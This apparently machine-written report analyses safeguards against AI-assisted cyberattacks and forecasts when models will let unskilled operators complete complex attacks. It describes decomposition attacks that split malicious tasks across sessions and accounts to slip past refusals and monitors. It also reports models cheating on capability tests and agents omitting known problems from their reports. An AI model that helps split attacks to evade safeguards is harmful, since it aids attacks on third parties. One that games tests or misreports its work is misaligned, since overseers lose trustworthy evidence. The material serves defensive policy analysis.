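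A false-alarm rate of 1.5% per conversation would be a nuisance for regular customers. If the alarms were independent, someone who held 50 harmless conversations would have about a 52% chance of triggering at least one. But the monitor used only GPT-4.1 mini, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes.

Attackers are also likely to be much rarer on a real service than in these tests. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) makes the same point about detecting attempts to copy models. In its experiments, 50 cooperating accounts made up 14–50% of the monitored accounts, but they would make up 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts.

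Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that when a service can't link an attacker's accounts, none of the monitors they tested both stopped attacks and spared ordinary users. Their suggested remedies include linking identities more reliably, making new ones harder to create, and controlling how people use the answers.

### Checking who the users are

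Identity checks help with the first two remedies. If a provider knows that several accounts belong to one person, it can read their histories together, and a ban is more likely to last. Banks already have to verify their customers, and Brown and colleagues suggest that AI providers could also make disposable accounts harder to open.

In April 2026, OpenAI shifted the emphasis of its cyber safeguards from restricting what a model can do to verifying who can use the most sensitive functions, according to Digital Today. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* reports that the company expanded the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tier could apply for a model with fewer restrictions on security work.

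These numbers measure how many people OpenAI approved, not how many attackers it kept out. A verified name doesn't prove good intentions. It helps mainly because the person has something to lose and the provider can connect their future requests.

An account's registered owner may also be a victim. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an attacker who used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks at sign-up therefore need support from continued monitoring, which might detect when a customer's account starts being used for very different work.

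Providers may reserve checks for the customers who pose the greatest risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan to screen heavy users and cap their requests. The evaluation scored the company 0% on proof that its containment measures, including access controls, would be sufficient.

### Restricting the strongest features

A provider can also restrict a capability to approved users. This works better than ordinary refusals against projects split into separate requests, because the provider needn't recognise the purpose of each request. If only approved users can ask a model to develop exploits, an unapproved user can't get one by leaving out what it is for.

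OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. This judgement covers the model's ability to carry out a whole chain of work, so restricting Astra withholds some integration skill as well as technical knowledge.

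OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and paying customers and developers were due to get access within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the general version could do defensive work such as secure code review, but OpenAI blocked exploit creation for the time being.

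The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in OpenAI's own tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These requests were recognisably prohibited, so the result doesn't show how often Astra would refuse harmless-looking fragments.

OpenAI warned that its protections might interrupt legitimate work. This problem is worst when attackers and defenders need the same fragment. Someone has to find a flaw before repairing or exploiting it, so a rule strict enough to stop every attacker would also leave many defenders without help.

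Anthropic's September report offers encouraging but limited evidence that safeguards help. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the cases, an attempt to copy a model, involved its strongest Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic says Mythos's safeguards greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber work. But these models were available for only part of the period, and the report covers only selected cases that Anthropic detected, so the absence of other cases doesn't prove that the safeguards prevented them.

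### Sharing information and banning accounts

When one provider catches an attacker, a warning can help others recognise the same person or infrastructure. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its September cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Its *Threat Intelligence* page also lists partners among the sources that help the company find misuse. Anthropic shared technical indicators with other AI laboratories after the copying campaigns, according to C# Corner's *Anthropic Sounds Alarm on “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation Attacks Threatening Model Security*.

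Such warnings are most useful after somebody has noticed an attack. They don't solve the harder problem of an attack split between two providers, each of which sees only harmless-looking fragments and has no reason to contact the other. To find such attacks, providers would have to compare information about many customers who aren't under suspicion. This would intrude on those customers' privacy and still produce many false alarms, because few customers are attackers.

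Banning an account is the simplest response once a provider is confident it is being misused. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, though that figure doesn't show how many attacks the bans stopped. After studying the accounts, it concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates low-risk from high-risk actors, and it updated its detectors to look for the behaviour of the riskiest group. This finding supports watching for signs of an organised campaign as well as for individual dangerous requests.

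Even a small chance of a ban can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of completing a long project. Take the earlier worker that gets 90% of steps right, with a verifier that catches 90% of its errors. Suppose each attempt also carries a 2% chance of a ban that ends the project. The chance of completing 20 steps correctly falls from 80% to 51%, and the chance of completing 100 falls from 33% to about 4%. The 2% is invented, and a ban that only delays the attacker would reduce these chances less. The attacker also keeps any fragments collected before the ban.

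### What if the attacker uses an open-weight model?

An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately has no account for a provider to suspend. Since the leading open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models, this is a serious objection to relying on a provider's safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that, after a refusal, one operator in Talos's records switched to an uncensored model, which completed the work.

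The safeguards can still matter if switching means using a less capable model. In the test by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult cyber exercises alone, but solved 36.7% to 40.0% when it directed GPT-5.2 workers. Without those guarded workers, the attacker would have lost all of these successes. Newer open-weight models can do more alone, so an attacker using one would probably lose less.

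A modest drop in reliability can also greatly reduce a long project's chance of success. Suppose switching models reduces the share of steps the model gets right from 90% to 80%, while the verifier still catches 90% of errors. The chance of getting all the steps right falls from 80% to 61% for a 20-step project, and from 33% to 8% for a 100-step project. The attacker also has more errors to check and repair. An expert may manage this, but an unskilled operator may not notice what went wrong, so a weaker model restores some of the need for human integration skill.

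Attackers without the hardware to run a model have to rent it or pay a company that hosts the model, and these companies can run checks. *Beyond Training* reports that Amazon's Bedrock service, which gives customers access to models on Amazon's servers, identifies each customer and provides audit logs. Such checks don't cover models run on private computers, but they could limit large operations that depend on rented hardware or hosted models.

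Safeguards that make attacks more expensive and less reliable are least effective against attackers who will accept any victim. If these attackers' success rate halves, they can try twice as many targets, as long as each attempt is cheap. The safeguards are more effective against an attacker who needs one long project to succeed, especially if failed attempts take weeks or alert the target. They have little effect on any attacker if an open-weight model can already do the whole job reliably.

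## When do forecasts put the end of the bottleneck, and what would test them?

None of the main published forecasts of AI progress predicts when an unskilled operator with an orchestrator will do as well as a skilled one. They give dates for related events, such as a model completing tasks that take a person a whole working day. Those dates can be used as a substitute, but the events differ enough to shift the answer by a year or more.

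### How the 2024 prediction turned out

The closest thing to a forecast about recomposition is from 2024, when Jones and colleagues expected misuse through combinations of models to grow. They gave no date or number but named four developments that would drive that growth.

| Expected driver | Evidence since 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger composers | On Brown and colleagues' biology questions, strong composers reached high scores with help, but the best ones gained little from it | Right about success, wrong about uplift for the best composers |
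| Stronger guarded models | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks in DecompBench than smaller models from the same developers | Not supported so far |
| A weak model that works as an agent and calls a strong one repeatedly | gpt-oss-120b solved no hard cyber exercises alone, but 36.7–40.0% when it directed GPT-5.2 workers | Right |
| Reinforcement learning that teaches a weak model to exploit a strong one | Developers have trained orchestrators this way on harmless tasks | Open |

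The evidence about guarded models was limited from the start. In the code-editing test, replacing Claude 3 Haiku with the much stronger Opus raised success by less than 8 points for four composers and slightly lowered it for the fifth.

The prediction about agents has held up best. The BOSSAI operator used both guarded and less restricted models in real attacks, although a person combined the results. In several other recorded attacks, one agent did nearly everything, so misuse also grew without models being combined.

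### How fast are time horizons growing?

Most attempts to put a date on future abilities start from the time horizon. If the horizon is $T_0$ now and doubles every $D$ months, it reaches a longer task length $T$ after

$$D \log_2 \frac{T}{T_0} \text{ months.}$$

Estimates of the doubling time $D$ have fallen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found about seven months for models released since 2019. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and reported 131 days for models released since 2023. By November, Newsroom America described METR's chart as doubling every four months. AISI estimated 4.7 months for cyber tasks, but newer models then exceeded that trend.

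| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, models since 2023, older tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, models since 2023, larger set of tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Newsroom America, on METR's chart | about 4 months | 8 times |

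Some of this acceleration comes from the choice of tasks, since the 165-day and 131-day figures cover the same period. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the trend steeper.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, adjusted for people who failed a task and for tasks that few people had attempted. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, whose faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

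The trend also includes the easy stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. In Lee's figures, OpenAI's models went from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with o1, and most of that rise fell within the easy stretch. A doubling time that includes those years may therefore exaggerate how fast models will cope with harder work. Above 30 minutes the relationship is close to linear again, so models get no similar boost in going from three hours to eight.

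### From three hours to eight

Eight hours is a convenient target because it is one working day and forecasters have given dates for it. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours in May 2026. Reaching eight hours takes $\log_2(8/3.1)$, or about 1.37, more doublings. Models would get there in late October 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in February 2027 if it doubles about every seven months.

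These dates look more precise than they are. Naam reads the starting value off METR's chart as four hours, which would bring the faster date forward to early September. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would shift the faster date by almost five months either way, to the end of May 2026 or the middle of March 2027.

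The first of the two dates has now passed, but the tasks used for the May figure could not have confirmed the forecast. If the ratio between Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons still holds, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of about 41 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks.

Analysts can estimate the 80% horizon of a model that METR hasn't tested from its score on Epoch AI's general index of ability, because the horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points. Naam's comparison of such estimates with real work implies 80% horizons of nearly nine hours for OpenAI's models and about six for Google's. On this evidence, the leading models' horizons were close to eight hours in the autumn of 2026, about when the four-month doubling time predicted.

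METR's own update, by Kinniment and colleagues, followed on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, it found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. That fits the faster extrapolation, but continued growth alone doesn't show when the 80% horizon passed eight hours.

### What did forecasters expect?

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published predictions from a panel of experts and from superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028.

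If the panel had METR's tasks in mind, these answers imply a severe slowdown. Reaching eight hours in the middle of 2028 would mean a doubling every 19 months from May 2026, and reaching it in the middle of 2030 would mean a doubling every three years. METR has reported no doubling time that long. The answers are easier to defend if panel members were thinking of ordinary office work, where agents do much worse.

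Forecasters who follow METR's chart closely have also guessed too low. On 14 January 2026, when the highest estimate was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By March she had published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was already at least 16 hours.

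Cotra's forecast allowed for faster growth than the long-run trend but was still too low. She warned that the 12-hour estimate was very noisy, though, so her forecast may have been less wrong than it looked.

### Why eight hours wouldn't end the bottleneck

An 80% success rate still isn't enough for long projects. If a month-long project consists of 20 pieces, each a day's work for a skilled person, then without a verifier, a model that gets each piece right 80% of the time completes the whole project about 1% of the time.

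An operator who can check less of the model's work needs a more reliable model. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, so the same calculation can give dates for them. The lower three rows use the earlier extrapolations from Mythos Preview's curve as starting values.

| Success rate needed | Horizon in May 2026 | Doublings to reach 8 hours | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
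|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 1.4 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| 90% | about 70 minutes | 2.8 | April 2027 | December 2027 |
| 95% | about 30 minutes | 4.0 | September 2027 | September 2028 |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | 6.9 | August 2028 | May 2030 |

The first row may be demanding enough for a project that an agent can easily test. The last two rows, whose dates are one to three and a half years later, are more relevant to a project that looks finished long before anybody can test it.

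METR's tasks also lack some difficulties that an attacker may face. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. They involve no other agents, seldom limit resources, and rarely penalize mistakes. An orchestrator, by definition, has to deal with other agents. An attacker may also face defenders who react to the first error, or a provider that bans the account.

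The chart seems to be a fair guide to the direction of progress but a poor guide to how well models now do messy work. Success on real research tasks at OpenAI has also risen, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace much human work.

Measuring horizons has also become harder because models sometimes cheat. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts to exploit faults in the test or use forbidden methods. METR detected such attempts more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. An unskilled operator who relies on automatic checks would also have trouble telling cheating from real success.

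### Reasons to expect a later date

Tests on real work point to a later date than METR's tasks do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, though a criminal might accept a worse result.

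OpenAI's figures for tasks of four to eight hours allow a rough extrapolation for real work. Unaided success rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, so the odds of success grew by a factor of 3.6 in seven months. In METR's model, if the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the odds of success on a task of fixed length grow by the same factor each month. If the odds keep growing as they did from March to October, success reaches 80% around September 2027.

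That is 11 months later than the faster extrapolation from METR's tasks. The later estimate rests on only two months of data from one company, whose researchers may change which work they give the agents as the agents improve. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. If that slower growth continues, a forecast of 2027 is too early.

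*METR Time Horizons* argues that progress on METR's own tasks will probably slow too, in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. While that share is small, developers can multiply the computing power used for reinforcement learning by moving resources from elsewhere. Once the share is large, that computing power can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

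Microsoft's director of AI and cybersecurity policy, Nicholas Butts, gave a different reason for caution in October 2026. He told NDTV that state hackers were experimenting with AI but were still far from the best humans. He said attackers mostly got in by old, reliable methods, then used AI to work faster and on a larger scale.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts published in February, similarly concluded that AI could help with many steps of an attack but couldn't yet reliably carry out a long one without people. Mythos Preview has since completed AISI's 32-step simulation, though on a network without defenders, so that conclusion needs updating.

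Butts may be right about the best humans, but that would not protect most targets, because few crimes require the best hacker in the world. His remark matters more for attacks on well-defended targets, where attackers will probably need human skill the longest.

### Reasons to expect an earlier date

The faster case depends mainly on AI speeding up its own development. METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

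If horizons doubled every two months instead of every four, the 99% horizon in the table above would reach eight hours in mid-2027 instead of August 2028. So a sustained speedup of this size would matter most for projects that need very high reliability.

There are good reasons to doubt that date. Anthropic's index consists of easily checked tasks, and METR warns that it may overstate the improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

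The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, but Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, two economists whom Naam cites, found that higher spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. If AI is the main cause, each better model helps to produce the next one sooner, but progress that depends mainly on spending will slow when budgets stop growing so quickly.

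Some prominent researchers now expect changes much larger than the end of the recomposition bottleneck. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as expecting an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, in 2027. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of a government within six months.

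Mother Jones describes the most extreme of these timelines as an outlier, even among people who worry about such risks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 a little below 50%. Such a system could almost certainly combine fragments. But an orchestrator could replace a skilled criminal long before AI replaced a leading research laboratory, so the bottleneck could end early even if all these predictions were wrong.

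The proxies suggest different dates for different projects. For short projects with quick, reliable checks, the bottleneck may already be gone or disappear within months. For projects that take several weeks and have faults that stay hidden, 2027 to 2030 is a reasonable range if current trends continue. These ranges are a judgement based on software and shouldn't be applied to laboratory work.

### A direct test

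An experiment could measure the bottleneck directly, instead of relying on time horizons, by giving novices and experts the same orchestrator and comparing how often their finished projects work. This design is a new proposal, not a published protocol.

1. The organisers test everyone's skill beforehand, without AI. This avoids judging skill from the results, which is a weakness of the evidence from recorded attacks.
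2. They randomly assign half of each group to work with the orchestrator and half to work without it. They also run the orchestrator with no operator, after giving it a one-sentence goal.
3. Everyone attempts harmless projects in a sealed computing environment (a sandbox). The projects need the same integration skill as harmful ones, with missing pieces, conflicting conventions and faults that appear only when the whole thing runs. In some versions, worker models can't know the project's purpose.
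4. Independent examiners check each finished project with tests that neither the participants nor the orchestrator can see.
5. The organisers repeat the experiment with new participants whenever a much stronger model comes out. They keep some projects secret, so that developers can't train models on them.

Some invented results show how to read such a series.

| Model generation | Novices with orchestrator | Experts with orchestrator | Orchestrator alone | Gap between novices and experts |
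|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 70% | 10% | 50 points |
| Second | 45% | 80% | 35% | 35 points |
| Third | 75% | 82% | 72% | 7 points |

Novices are already much more dangerous in the second generation, but skill still makes a large difference. By the third, the bottleneck is almost gone for these projects. The orchestrator alone does nearly as well as a novice using it, so novices succeed almost entirely because of the model.

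If the projects are so easy that everyone succeeds, or so hard that everyone fails, the gap is zero and the result is uninformative. A mix of projects that take a few hours, a few days and a few weeks would show where the gap begins. Participants should also have time to retry, since a real attacker can spend weeks on a problem.

An experiment needs many participants to show that novices have caught up with experts. If both groups have the same true success rate of about 50%, the experiment needs about 310 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that novices are less than 10 percentage points behind. For a margin of 20 points, it needs about 80 per group. The 2026 laboratory trial with novices had 153 participants in total.

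The organisers could add automated defenders to some projects. They could also record every change experts made to the orchestrator's work. That would show which part of integration skill still accounted for the gap, and whether a better verifier could replace it.

### What should change a forecast?

Until somebody runs such a test, some observations would be good reasons to bring the date forward:

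- METR or another tester measures an 80% horizon well above eight hours, using tasks that people have actually completed and not just estimated times.
- Horizons at 90% or 95% grow faster than the 50% horizon. This would mean that models were becoming dependable as well as more capable.
- The share of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that need human intervention falls from more than half to a tenth or less, while the tasks stay about as hard.
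- Agents finish AISI's simulated attacks after it adds active defences.
- Models reliably find faults that other people have hidden in plausible finished work, without a test that reveals them.
- Logs show someone with little skill keeping a complicated system working for months, or getting into a chosen and well-defended target, without expert help.

Others would push it back:

- Benchmark horizons keep doubling while success on real work levels off.
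- New models top the general indexes but still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.
- Doubling times lengthen for a year or more on a set of tasks that is long enough to measure them.
- Agents continue to leave known problems out of their reports, or become better at passing checks without doing the work.
- Experts gain as much from each new orchestrator as novices do, so the gap between them doesn't shrink.
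- Developers or governments slow the development of the strongest models, including open-weight ones. A pause that covered only guarded models would matter less, since open-weight models could catch up.

Several kinds of news should barely change the forecast. An attack that uses 100 agents doesn't necessarily need less human skill than one that uses ten. A long list of victims may reflect low-effort attempts against weak targets. Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work are also weak evidence, and METR gave very little weight to those from Anthropic, according to Infobae. Even an accurate figure would show how much AI helps experts, while the bottleneck depends on how far novices can get without experts.
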